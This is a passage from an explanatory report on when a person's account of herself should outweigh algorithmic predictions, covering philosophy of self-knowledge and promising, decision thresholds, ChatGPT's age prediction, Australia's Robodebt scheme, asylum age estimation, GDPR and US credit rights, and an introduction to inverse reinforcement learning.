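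That depends on why her word counts. The philosopher Casey Doyle, in *There's Something About Authority*, defines first-person authority as a presumption that someone is right when she says what conscious mental state she is in. Under this definition, anyone who wants to defeat the presumption must be able to explain what led her astray. Suppose a man at a party says he wants to go home. Someone who disagrees with him needs an explanation, such as that he is sulking and really wants an apology. Pointing out that most people who say this end up staying isn't enough. Barz, in *Still Pessimistic About First-Person Authority*, doubts that any definition, including Doyle's, is both correct and philosophically significant. Even if everyone accepted a definition, we would still need to know why such a presumption is justified.

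### The person as the best-informed source

The most familiar justification is that people have privileged access to their own minds:

1. The source most likely to be right about a question deserves the most weight.
2. Each person is the source most likely to be right about her own mind.
3. So her word deserves the most weight on questions about her own mind.

The argument from privileged access makes a person's authority about her own mind depend on her track record, much as Meehl wanted clinicians' confidence to depend on theirs. If a model has a better record on some question about her mind, it becomes the authority on that question. The evidence on introspection suggests this could already happen for some questions. If privileged access were the only reason to listen to people, a perfectly accurate model would end every dispute about their minds.

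### Making up one's own mind

The philosopher Richard Moran gives a different reason, which doesn't depend on anyone's track record. If someone asks whether you think it will rain, you normally consider the clouds and the forecast rather than your own psychology. Once you conclude that it will rain, you have also found out what you believe. Intentions work in a similar way, since you find out whether you intend to take a job by deciding whether to take it. The argument goes like this:

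1. A person normally says what she believes or intends by settling what is true or what to do.
2. Nobody else can settle that for her. An observer can only predict how she will settle it, or find out how she already has.
3. So a prediction can't take the place of her answer, however accurate it is.

To test this, Moran imagines people who know their own attitudes with perfect accuracy, but only in the way a mind-reader would know someone else's. A woman in therapy might be convinced by overwhelming evidence that she feels betrayed by her brother. Yet when she thinks about what he did, she can't conclude that he betrayed her. She can report the feeling, but she can't endorse it or connect it to reasons. More accurate information about herself, even from a perfect model, wouldn't help her do so.

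Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, distinguishes predicting from deciding by the reasons that bear on each. Your opponent's skill helps you predict whether you will lose a tennis match, but to decide whether to lose on purpose, you need reasons for losing, such as saving your strength. In another example, neuroscientists implant a chip in your brain and tell you that it will send you for a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, but your belief doesn't get you out of the chair. To make you walk intentionally, they have to make you decide to walk.

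Hieronymi thinks a person can sensibly decide to do something while being certain that she will do it, though some philosophers conclude otherwise. Suppose a close friend is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust her judgment completely. You haven't decided yet, because you don't see the reasons as she expects you to. As you come to see them, you will probably become even more confident that she knows you well. Certainty about the outcome doesn't make deciding pointless, as long as the outcome depends on your decision. By contrast, someone with a 30% chance of a genetic illness that no action can affect is uncertain about the outcome but can't decide whether she gets the illness.

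A perfect model could therefore end a dispute about what someone will do without making the decision for her. It could also predict how happy each choice would make her. *Uncomfortable Decisions* (Bloom and Paul, 2022) considers a choice between becoming a dentist and becoming a pianist. She would rate her happiness at +4 as a dentist and +2 as a pianist, but as a pianist she would find a life devoted to music much more satisfying. Paul argues that each career would change what the person wants, so either future self would be glad of the choice. The model could be right about both ratings without showing which of these people she should become.

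Bloom and Paul agree that people want to make such decisions themselves. Bloom thinks people would be comfortable relying on an AI's figures if they made the final choice. Paul thinks they also need to imagine each life for themselves, which may be impossible when the choice will change them.

### Promising against the odds

Predictions and decisions are harder to keep apart when someone promises to do something that most people fail to do. *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015) describes this problem for people who decide to quit smoking or promise lifelong fidelity. Because they can foresee temptation, they may be unable to predict that they will follow through, which seems to make the commitment insincere or irresponsible.

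In *Evidence, agency and bad faith*, a 3:AM interview about his book, the philosopher Berislav Marušić rejects the solution of promising only to try. A promise to try is weaker than a promise to succeed, because someone who tries hard for two weeks and then gives up could claim to have kept it.

Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, defend the full promise with the example of a marathon that allots its places by lottery. You have an 80% chance of getting a place. If you get one, and nothing outside your control stops you, you have an 80% chance of actually running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but you can't treat them alike. You can decide to run if you get a place. You can't decide to run if you run, because that wouldn't be a decision at all. Their argument, applied to promises, is roughly this:

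1. Whether she keeps the promise is up to her.
2. When something is up to a person, she should reach a view about it by weighing the reasons for doing it, not by estimating whether she will.
3. Her reasons are good enough, even allowing for how hard it will be.
4. So she can reasonably conclude that she will do it, and promise to, even if the odds are against her.

Marušić and Schwenkler think she should still take the odds into account. The risk of failure is evidence of how difficult the task is, so she should consider whether it is worth the effort and plan for the difficulty, for instance by joining a training group. She may also make exceptions for good reasons to stop running, such as an injured ankle, but not for simply wanting to stay in bed.

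They also don't claim that she *knows* she will succeed. Someone who does a long calculation correctly, but has evidence that she often makes mistakes, doesn't know that her answer is right. Similarly, a runner's evidence that she may give up can keep her from knowing that she will finish, even if her decision was good.

This reasoning applies to only part of the borrower's 12% risk of default. Suppose, of the 12 borrowers in 100 who default, 8 lose their job or fall ill and 4 spend too much. She can't decide not to lose her job or fall ill, so she has to treat the 8% like a lottery. But whether she overspends is up to her, and it would be odd for her to say, "I'll stick to my budget, though there's a 4% chance I won't." The lender has no reason to treat the two risks differently.

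### A smoker with a 10% chance

*Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) uses the example of a smoker who decides to quit and throws away the cigarettes. Suppose Nadia does this and promises her friend Joe that she will never smoke again. A model matches her with 100 past smokers who had similar records and made the same decision just as sincerely. Ten of them didn't smoke for the next year, so the model puts her chance of doing the same at 10%.

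Her insurer should use the 10%. Suppose each smoker costs it an extra $1,000 a year. If it charged 100 people like Nadia the non-smoker's price because they had promised to quit, it would lose about $90,000, assuming the ten who quit cost nothing extra. It could instead charge all of them the smoker's price and refund $1,000 to anyone who stays off cigarettes for a year and passes nicotine tests. It would then pay about ten refunds.

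Nadia can say "I'm going to quit" as the conclusion of her own deliberation. A bet shows how far this conclusion differs from an ordinary belief. At fair odds for a 10% chance, a $1 stake wins $9. If her belief that she will quit were like her belief that tomorrow is Tuesday, she ought to bet her family's savings on it. Of 100 people who made that bet, 90 would lose the money. Marušić and Schwenkler acknowledge that no bookmaker will think as she does. It seems to me that her decision entitles her to act and plan as someone who is quitting, but not to risk other people's money as though success were likely.

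Joe's position is less clear. Marušić thinks a friend can reasonably trust someone against the odds, provided she is trustworthy. But Joe seems unable to judge Nadia's trustworthiness without considering how reliable she is. Suppose he knows that she once kept another difficult resolution for a whole year. If 6 of the 10 smokers who succeeded and 18 of the 90 who failed had done the same, her chance rises to 25% (6 of 24). That gives Joe reason to be more confident, but the insurer could use the same fact.

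Joe can still respond to Nadia in ways the insurer has no reason to. He can take her at her word, stop smoking around her, and agree to be the person she phones when she wants a cigarette. He can do all this without thinking she is likely to succeed, and it may help her. But if he were deciding whether his asthmatic son should live with her for a year, he would have to consider the odds as the insurer does, because his son would suffer if she failed.

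### Planning for failure without giving in to it

A critic of Marušić could say that Nadia needs the 10% for her own planning too. If she thinks only about how hard quitting will be, she may decide to rely on willpower. Problem gamblers sometimes ask casinos to ban them because they expect to give in otherwise. The probability of failure seems the best reason for such precautions, especially when they are expensive.

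Hieronymi accepts that people can use evidence of their own weakness both to predict failure and to plan around it. Nadia's reasons for quitting support a future in which she quits, while the evidence about her suggests she won't. The best response is to find a strategy that would make the evidence favour quitting too. For example, if a treatment programme would raise her chance of quitting from 10% to 60%, joining it would give her a better plan and Joe a better reason for confidence.

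The same prediction can also serve as an excuse. Hieronymi discusses an example from the philosopher Stephen White about Pierre, who is bad at keeping secrets. Pierre expects to betray a friend's secret eventually, so he tells it now, when it will make him popular. White objects that Pierre is using his weakness to gain something he would have to give up if he were more loyal. In another version, Pierre reveals the secret now because he expects he would otherwise reveal it later, when it would cause much more harm. That seems acceptable, since he is trying to limit the damage. Similarly, if Nadia expects to relapse, she has a reason to keep cigarettes out of the house, but not to light one tonight on the grounds that she will be smoking by March anyway.

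Broken resolutions create a similar problem. Moran uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a gambler who has sworn to stop to describe two ways of avoiding responsibility. The gambler can dismiss his history and announce that he is a new man. Or he can say that his friends know the odds as well as he does and should plan accordingly, as if he had no more control over his gambling than over the weather. If Nadia is quitting for the sixth time, Joe may fairly ask what is different. She can state her intention by saying "I've decided," but that gives him little reason to expect success. After five failures, he may even wonder whether she has really decided, particularly if she has changed nothing else.

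### Statistical evidence in court

In *Listening to algorithms* (2024), Doyle starts from the thought that something is out of place about leaving an inquiry into one's own mind to AI. The paper compares this with the use of algorithms in criminal law. In both cases, the person feels entitled to be treated as an exception to a verdict based on a certain kind of evidence. Doyle argues that *agentialism*, the kind of view Moran holds, can justify this feeling. On this view, people have authority over their attitudes because those attitudes are theirs to form and revise.

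Philosophers of law often discuss cases like one in which a camera films 100 prisoners in a yard, and 95 of them attack a guard while 5 stand aside. Nobody can identify any of them from the film. A prisoner chosen at random has a 95% chance of being guilty, but most people think it would be wrong to convict him on that basis, even though they might accept the word of a witness who is right 95% of the time. A common explanation is that the witness would probably have said something different if this prisoner were innocent, while the film would have been the same.

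Nadia can make a similar complaint about her 10%, because the model would have given her that figure whether she was going to be one of the 10 who succeed or one of the 90 who fail. But the prisoner can't change whether he attacked the guard, and can only hope that someone finds better evidence. Nadia can still make herself an exception by not smoking, which is why an appeal to agency suits her case.

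The comparison has limits. A model may use evidence that depends closely on what Nadia herself does. If her bank records show that she bought cigarettes this morning, she can't complain that the model is judging her by what other people did. A conviction also needs a stronger justification than an insurance price, because it blames and punishes someone for a particular act. The insurer can charge Nadia according to the 10% without accusing her of anything.

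### What a person can't decide about herself

If first-person authority comes from making up one's own mind, it can't cover things that people don't settle that way. The philosopher Quassim Cassam thinks other philosophers have concentrated too much on trivial examples, such as knowing that you believe you are wearing socks. *The Value of Self-Knowledge*, a draft chapter of Cassam's book *Self-Knowledge for Humans*, contrasts these with "substantial" self-knowledge, which includes knowledge of one's own character. For example, someone thinking of joining the army would do well to find out whether he is a coward.

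He can't find out by deciding that courage is good. Cassam also notes that a generous person can act generously without knowing that she is generous. In another of his examples, Woody, a fastidious teenager, drops popcorn on the cinema floor to fit in with his friends, and inwardly cringes. He is fastidious whether or not he knows it. Cassam argues from these cases that people can be true to themselves without knowing themselves. The cases also show why agency gives no one special authority over their own traits, because Woody's opinion of himself doesn't determine what he is like.

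Moods and habits are similar. A man can decide to drink less coffee, but that doesn't change how much he drank last month, and his bank may have a better record of it than he does. People don't decide whom they're sexually attracted to either. The New World's *Everyday philosophy on knowing yourself* describes a woman whose Netflix and Spotify recommendations seemed to reflect her bisexuality before she had realised it. The column adds that plenty of people who enjoy the same films and music are not gay or bisexual. The recommendations could have given her a reason to consider whether she was bisexual, but they couldn't have shown that she was.

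The boundary isn't always sharp. Lawlor (2010) describes a spectrum of self-knowledge, from effortless cases, such as knowing that you believe you are awake, to the deep self-knowledge people seek in therapy. Everyday cases, such as knowing that you think a friend is making a mistake, fall in between. You may have to reflect before you can say what you think, and this can involve both noticing what you already think and working out what to think.

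Self-deception is a harder problem, because it affects even the attitudes that agency is supposed to cover. Suppose a woman says that she has forgiven her brother, but she hasn't answered his calls for a year. By Doyle's definition, someone can defeat the presumption in her favour by explaining her mistake, for instance by suggesting that she wants to think of herself as forgiving. Moran also accepts that what people say about their attitudes has to answer to the evidence. The call log is a good reason for her to think again. But only she can then decide whether she still holds his behaviour against him, even if a model correctly predicts that she won't return his next call.

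Agentialism is disputed. Campbell and Greenberg (2023), in *Mental agency and rational subjectivity*, challenge the idea that people know their beliefs, and are responsible for them, because the mind's workings are things people do. One obvious difficulty is that many beliefs form without deliberation. Someone who looks out of the window and sees rain doesn't decide to believe that it is raining. An agentialist can reply that she could still reconsider the belief if she learned that a film crew was spraying water on the glass. That reply works better for beliefs and intentions than for anything that doesn't change in response to reasons, such as a headache.

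### Descriptions that change the person

Razinsky argues that how people understand themselves helps make them who they are. If so, this report has been partly mistaken in assuming, for convenience, that someone's character and feelings are fixed facts that her own account and the model's prediction either match or don't. An algorithm might contain more facts about a woman than she knows, but having those facts is different in kind from her continuing effort to make sense of her own experience.

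In Moran's example, a proud man who comes to see his pride as a sin is no longer proud in quite the same way as someone who is pleased with himself, even if he is wrong about whether pride is sinful. Simply calling it a sin, without really seeing it that way, has no such effect. An outsider's description doesn't change his pride unless he accepts it or reacts to it.

Razinsky also argues that people's failure to know themselves fully is essential to being a subject, so perfect knowledge that bypassed this failure would not really be knowledge of them. This seems less convincing. If a doctor realises that a patient is depressed and hasn't noticed, the doctor's knowledge includes the patient's ignorance. Even if blind spots are essential to being a person, they don't make what people say about themselves more accurate.

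The better argument, that self-understanding partly shapes the self, creates a problem for even a perfect model if people see its predictions. Suppose people like Nadia have a 10% chance of quitting if the model tells them 10%, and 30% if it tells them 30%, because the higher figure encourages them. Both forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, so accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other. If someone always does the opposite of what she is told she will do, any yes-or-no prediction will be wrong once she hears it.

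Systems that never state a prediction can have similar effects. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2025) argues that recommendation algorithms both help and hinder people in being their authentic selves, and that authenticity depends partly on self-understanding. If a music service predicts that a teenager likes sad songs and plays him little else, he may come to think of himself as melancholy. The service's later predictions about him will then be more accurate, partly because of its earlier ones.

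### Which statements this authority covers

Agency gives people special authority over only some of the six kinds of self-report.

| Kind of self-report | Can she settle it by making up her mind? | What a better model could correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fact on record | No | Her memory of the fact |
| Present state | No, if it is a sensation or mood | Possibly her description of it, but rarely with an independent check |
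| Trait | No, though she can decide to act differently | Her view of how she compares with other people |
| Cause of her own behaviour | No, though she can say which reasons she still accepts | Her account of what influenced her |
| Future conduct | Only the part that depends on her later choices | Her estimate of how likely she is to do it |
| Intention or value | Yes, for what she intends and what she endorses | Her estimate of how far she will act on it |

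Agency can't be the only reason to believe people about themselves, as pain shows. Nobody decides to be in pain, so a patient's authority about her own pain comes from her privileged access to it. In principle, a measurement with a better track record than her reports could weaken that authority, but no such measurement exists.

A statement about values, such as "I value privacy," can mean two things. If a woman means that privacy usually guides what she buys, a model's prediction based on her purchase history may be more accurate than her own account. If she means that she thinks privacy should guide what she buys, her purchases don't prove her wrong, though they may show that she has failed to live up to her values or give her a reason to reconsider them.

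Even where a person has this authority, it doesn't extend to other people's decisions. The lender can accept that the borrower intends to repay and still refuse the loan.

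## Decide who must prove what, and how a prediction can be contested

Even if the borrower and the lender both accept the 12%, the lender still has to decide whether that is too risky, which depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. Suppose again that the lender loses $600 if it lends to someone who defaults (a miss). If it refuses someone who would have repaid (a false alarm), it loses the $100 it would have earned.

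Let p be the probability of default, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Refusing applicants with this risk costs (1 − p) × F each on average, and lending to them costs p × M. Refusing is therefore cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

This lender's threshold is 100 / 700, or about 14%. The lender should make the loan, and it can do so without doubting its model or relying on the borrower's promise.

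These are only the lender's costs. If a refusal would also cost her $300 more for a loan elsewhere, and the lender counted that, F would be $400 and the threshold would be 40%. Data about defaults can't show whether the lender ought to count her loss.

### Why a reversible action needs less evidence

The harm a false alarm does depends on how someone uses the prediction. Suppose a bank's model puts the chance that a payment is fraudulent at 5%, and the fraud would cost $500. The bank could hold the payment until the customer answers a text message. If a needless message causes an honest customer about $1 worth of trouble, the bank should send it when the chance of fraud is above 1 / 501, or about 0.2%, so 5% is high enough. Closing her account might cost an honest customer $1,000. The bank should do that only when the chance of fraud is above 1,000 / 1,500, or about 67%, so 5% is far too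 low.

A reversible action does little harm only if the person affected manages to reverse it. Suppose one honest customer in ten doesn't see the text, and the missed payment costs that customer $200. The average cost of a false alarm is then about $21 (0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $200), and the threshold rises to 4%, so a 5% risk barely justifies the text. Anyone who defends a low threshold by pointing to an appeal process therefore needs to know how many people with a good case never appeal.

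### ChatGPT's age predictions

People state their age when they open a ChatGPT account, but a model estimates whether each account belongs to someone under 18, and it can override a stated adult age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), which announced the system in January, says the model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person uses it, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the person talks about.

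OpenAI puts an account into the teen version of ChatGPT if its model estimates that the user is under 18 or if the user gives an age from 13 to 17 (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, August 2026). So OpenAI believes a user who says she is 15 but checks one who says she is 25. This resembles the Vanderbilt rule of believing disclosures of suicidal thoughts and checking denials. It makes sense for a similar reason, since teenagers have more to gain from posing as adults than most adults have from posing as teenagers.

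For an adult, the teen version of ChatGPT is usually an annoyance. Her account stays active and she sees no ads, but ChatGPT limits some features and reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent roleplay. These limits matter more to someone who uses it to write crime novels than to someone who uses it for recipes.

When OpenAI moves an adult to the teen version, it emails her and shows her a prompt to verify her age. An outside company, Persona, may ask for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age prediction. If Persona confirms that she is an adult, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting her age. She can also email OpenAI to object to its use of her data for age prediction.

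In January OpenAI promised that adults in this position would always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age. The help page still says they can verify at any time, but it adds that availability varies by account and that a temporary fault in the mobile apps is showing the option to some users who can't use it.

An adult who takes a selfie to contest a prediction of her age may be relying on another prediction, since Persona can estimate her age from her face. Both predictions could wrongly classify a 19-year-old as a minor if she talks about homework and looks young. An ID is much better evidence because it records her date of birth.

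### How many flagged users are adults

OpenAI's announcements and help page give no error rates. The best-known figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported that the system at one point classed about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026). With about 100 million teenagers using ChatGPT every week, that would be millions of people. OpenAI replied that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof.

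That figure concerns minors whom the system mistakes for adults. An adult placed in the teen version needs to know how often it mistakes adults for minors, and invented numbers can show why. Suppose 1,000,000 accounts state an adult age, and 5% of them belong to minors. The model flags 80% of the minors (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of the adults alone (its *specificity*).

| | Accounts | Flagged | Not flagged |
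|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 50,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults | 950,000 | 47,500 | 902,500 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 87,500 | 912,500 |

Of the 87,500 flagged accounts, 47,500 (54%) belong to adults. That share would fall only to 52% if the model caught 88% of minors instead of 80%, but it would fall to 19% if the model left 99% of adults unflagged. The reported 12% therefore hardly helps an adult who wants to know how common her situation is.

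The system can be reasonable even if most of the people it flags are adults. A flagged account in this example has a 46% chance of belonging to a minor. If leaving a minor in the adult version is four times as bad as putting an adult in the teen version, an account should go in the teen version when its chance of belonging to a minor is above 1 / (1 + 4), or 20%. But 46% is an average. Some flagged accounts will have a 90% chance and others perhaps 10%, and the threshold applies to each account separately. OpenAI would have to set its cutoff so that every flagged account had more than a 20% chance of belonging to a minor.

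Appeals would change these numbers. Suppose 70% of the wrongly flagged adults verify their age, and 10% of the flagged minors pass the check with somebody else's ID. That leaves 36,000 minors and 14,250 adults in the teen version. A user who hasn't appealed is now more likely to be a minor (72%), but more than a quarter of these users are still adults.

Some adults have said they would rather leave than verify their age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes paying subscribers who were placed in the teen version, and quotes one user who would cancel and delete the account if OpenAI asked for a selfie. Complaints like these can't show how common the mistake is, but they do show that verification is a bigger burden for some people than a minute of lost time, which raises F.

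OpenAI has been fairly open about how it weighs the two mistakes. *Building towards age prediction* (2025) says that OpenAI puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes the company as saying that asking adults for ID is a privacy compromise but "a worthy tradeoff". An adult can reject that weighting even if they accept every estimate the model makes.

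### When the protection or the detection fails

M, the harm from a miss, should include only harm that the teen version would prevent. The nonprofit Common Sense Media tested that version in *ChatGPT for Teens* (October 2026). ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual roleplay on teen accounts, but it offered no hotline, professional or other medical resource in about a quarter of the cases where child psychiatrists had judged one necessary. The case for overriding a person's statement that they are an adult is therefore stronger when the concern is sexual roleplay than when it is support in a crisis.

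The testers also checked whether the system would detect minors posing as adults. They registered several accounts with an age of 19 and wrote about 1,000 prompts over seven days on topics such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT automatically gives the teen version to users who enter their age as 13 at sign-up, but it never moved any of these accounts to that version, even when testers said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age in its replies.

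The test was small, and adults played the teenagers. Real 13-year-olds might reveal their age in ways the testers didn't, and seven days may have been too short. But it shows that a system can override what someone said at signup and still not act on a much more specific statement she makes later. The later statement is also more believable, since someone who has claimed to be 19 has little reason to add that she is really 13.

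### Robodebt: annual averages against fortnightly reports

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used income records to overrule welfare recipients in a scheme known as Robodebt. The calculation needed no machine learning. The department divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year and compared the result with what she had declared each fortnight while receiving benefits. LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that people with a discrepancy got a letter telling them to disprove the claim or pay.

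Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stops work and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her annual income is $13,000, which averages $500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight, the calculation implies that the department overpaid her by $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. She actually owes nothing. (The benefit rule here is simplified.)

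The tax record and her fortnightly reports are both correct, and they don't conflict because they cover different periods. The mistake is treating an average as a record of each fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that this assumes stable earnings all year. Stable earnings are unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, whose academic year doesn't coincide with the tax year.

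The law required the department to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier to clear themselves. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year. The department had the power to demand these documents itself, but left that to the recipients.

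A person's failure to produce old payslips is weak evidence that she owes money. Suppose half of the people who got letters had a debt, and that 60% of those who did couldn't find their payslips, compared with 50% of those who owed nothing. Then 55% of the people without payslips would owe money (60 of 110), and treating a missing payslip as proof of debt would be wrong for the other 45%.

The threshold rule also counts against the scheme. If the department wrongly demands $2,600 from the student, she loses $2,600 along with time and peace of mind. If it fails to recover a real debt of that size, the government loses $2,600. F is therefore at least as large as M, so the department should have been more than 50% sure before demanding payment. Suppose it was exactly 50% sure and could get the payslips from her employer for $50. Demanding the money without checking would have an expected cost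 of at least $1,300, far more than the $50 for the payslips.

The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. According to the commission's *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, averaging as the department used it gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law. Albanese's government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

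A court approved a further class action settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That is well above the value of the debts it had tried to collect. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that in September the government was preparing a law to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax and income tests.

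Both systems leave it to the person to prove the computer wrong. An adult ChatGPT user usually has a passport or driving licence that proves her age, while OpenAI has no right to look up her birth certificate. The Australian student may have lost her payslips years ago, but the department could have demanded copies. It seems fairest to ask for proof from whichever side can get it more easily, and to delay any serious consequence until that side has had time to provide it.

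### Asylum seekers who say they are children

A person may have no proof of what he says about himself. Asylum seekers often arrive without documents, and in Britain officials may think that someone who says he is 16 is an adult. They can treat him as an adult straight away only if his appearance and demeanour very strongly suggest that he is significantly over 18. Social workers assess other disputed cases.

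In July 2025 Angela Eagle, then the minister for border security and asylum, told Parliament that the Home Office would test software that estimates age from a photograph of a person's face. If further testing went well, the Home Office planned to add the software to the existing assessments during 2026. The plan as announced did not make the software's estimate decisive.

Here the harms are roughly the reverse of those at OpenAI, because the model would be used to reject a claim to be a child. A child whom officials mistake for an adult may have to share a room with adult strangers or spend time in detention. It is also dangerous to mistake an adult for a child, since he may then live among children. If the government regards the first mistake as nine times as bad as the second, officials should treat someone as an adult only if the chance that he is one exceeds 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

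Suppose the software's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, and ignore how common each age is among the people tested. An estimate of 20 then means about a 79% chance that the person is at least 18, which isn't enough. The estimate would have to be about 21 for a 90% chance, and nearly 24 for a 99% chance. The software couldn't reliably distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old, though it could support a claim to be under 18 from someone whose face looks 15.

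The software could be less accurate for the people it would judge than for those in its training data. Hardship may age a face, and a developer can't measure the error well with few photographs of Eritrean or Afghan teenagers whose birth dates are reliably known. Someone without documents also can't correct a mistake the way an adult ChatGPT user can, so the possibility of appeal is a much weaker argument for a low threshold.

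### Rights to an explanation, a correction and a review

People who can't persuade an organisation may have legal rights against it. These rights differ in whether they let someone correct the *inputs* to a prediction, such as a record of a late payment that never happened, or the *inference* drawn from them, such as a 12% risk of default. Correcting the inputs wouldn't have helped the Australian student, whose annual income was recorded correctly.

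In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a human review it. The borrower could show the reviewer her contract for a better-paid job, which wasn't in the model's data. However, the reviewer doesn't have to change the result.

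In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court rejected credit agencies' argument that they only calculated scores and the lenders made the decisions. The case concerned a woman who had been refused a loan and wanted to know how the German agency SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrets. Under the ruling, an applicant may have rights against the agency as well as the lender.

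In February 2025, the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitled the customer to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it may be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the details are trade secrets, it must give them to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

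An explanation can show someone what to challenge. Article 16 of the GDPR gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, and guidance from European data protection authorities applies this right to scores and profiles as well as the data behind them. The right is easiest to use when the inference concerns a checkable fact, such as whether someone is under 18. Repaying the loan wouldn't disprove the borrower's 12% risk of default, so she would have to show that some of the inputs were wrong or that the method was unsound.

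It is doubtful whether moving an adult into ChatGPT's teen version affects her seriously enough for Article 22 to apply, so Article 16 may be more useful to her. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it.

American law concentrates on notices to people who are refused credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must give an applicant the specific main reasons for a refusal, or tell her she can ask for them. Saying her score was too low isn't specific enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also entitles her to the name of the agency that supplied it, her score, the main factors that lowered the score, and a free copy of the report. She can dispute anything inaccurate or incomplete in the report, and the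 agency must normally investigate within 30 days.

| Legal right | Can she correct an input? | Can she correct the inference? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15: explanation | No, but she can learn which data mattered | No, but she can learn how the system reached it |
| GDPR Article 16: correction | Yes | Yes if a fact disproves it; a probability is much harder |
| GDPR Article 22: human review | She can raise the error | She can contest the decision, but the reviewer may uphold it |
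| US notice of reasons | No, but the reasons may reveal an error | No |
| US credit report dispute | Yes | No, if the data behind the score are accurate |

If the late payment on an American borrower's credit report belongs to somebody else, she can have it removed, and her score will probably improve. If it is hers, but she paid late only because she was in hospital, the report is accurate and her score doesn't change. If the credit bureau's investigation doesn't settle a dispute, she can add a statement to her file, though the bureau may limit it to 100 words. A person who reads the file may take her explanation into account, but the law doesn't require her score to reflect it.

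## Infer values from behaviour: how AI systems do it and why behaviour alone is not enough

A credit bureau only has to predict whether a borrower will repay, so it can leave her explanation out of her score. An AI system that acts on someone's behalf also has to know what that person wants. It can use their *stated preferences* (what they say they want) or their *revealed preferences* (what their choices suggest they want). Much of the theory of how machines could learn human values relies on revealed preferences.

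### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function* that scores each action in each situation, and a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first methods in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* in 2000.

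Instead of copying a person's behaviour directly, a machine can infer a reward function from it. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a reward function is often a much shorter description of what someone does, and it can guide a machine in situations where nobody has shown it what to do. For example, a self-driving car that has learned how drivers trade speed against hard braking can apply that trade-off on a road it has never driven on.

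Suppose a robot is carrying coffee across a living room, and its owner steers it around the rug. The robot could learn from this in four steps.

1. List her options. She could have sent it around the rug or across it.
2. List her possible goals. Going around costs 1 point in lost time. Crossing the rug costs 3 points if she wants to keep it clean, and nothing if she doesn't care.
3. Assume a link between goals and choices. Researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always:

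   P(choice) = exp(β × reward of that choice) / sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

β describes how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at high β she almost always picks the better one. With β = 1, she would send the robot around the rug 88% of the time if she cares about it and 27% of the time if she doesn't.
4. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, one trip around the rug raises the chance that she cares about it to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27), or 77%. A second trip raises it to 91%.

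Researchers call this link *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula in physics. One justification, from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020), is that the formula adds the fewest further assumptions about how a person chooses if all we know about her is how close she gets to the best reward on average.

Most real behaviour is a series of actions, so the method adds up the reward over all of them. This helps separate goals from means. Someone who walks to the bus stop in the rain probably wants to get to work, not to get wet.

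### The case for relying on behaviour

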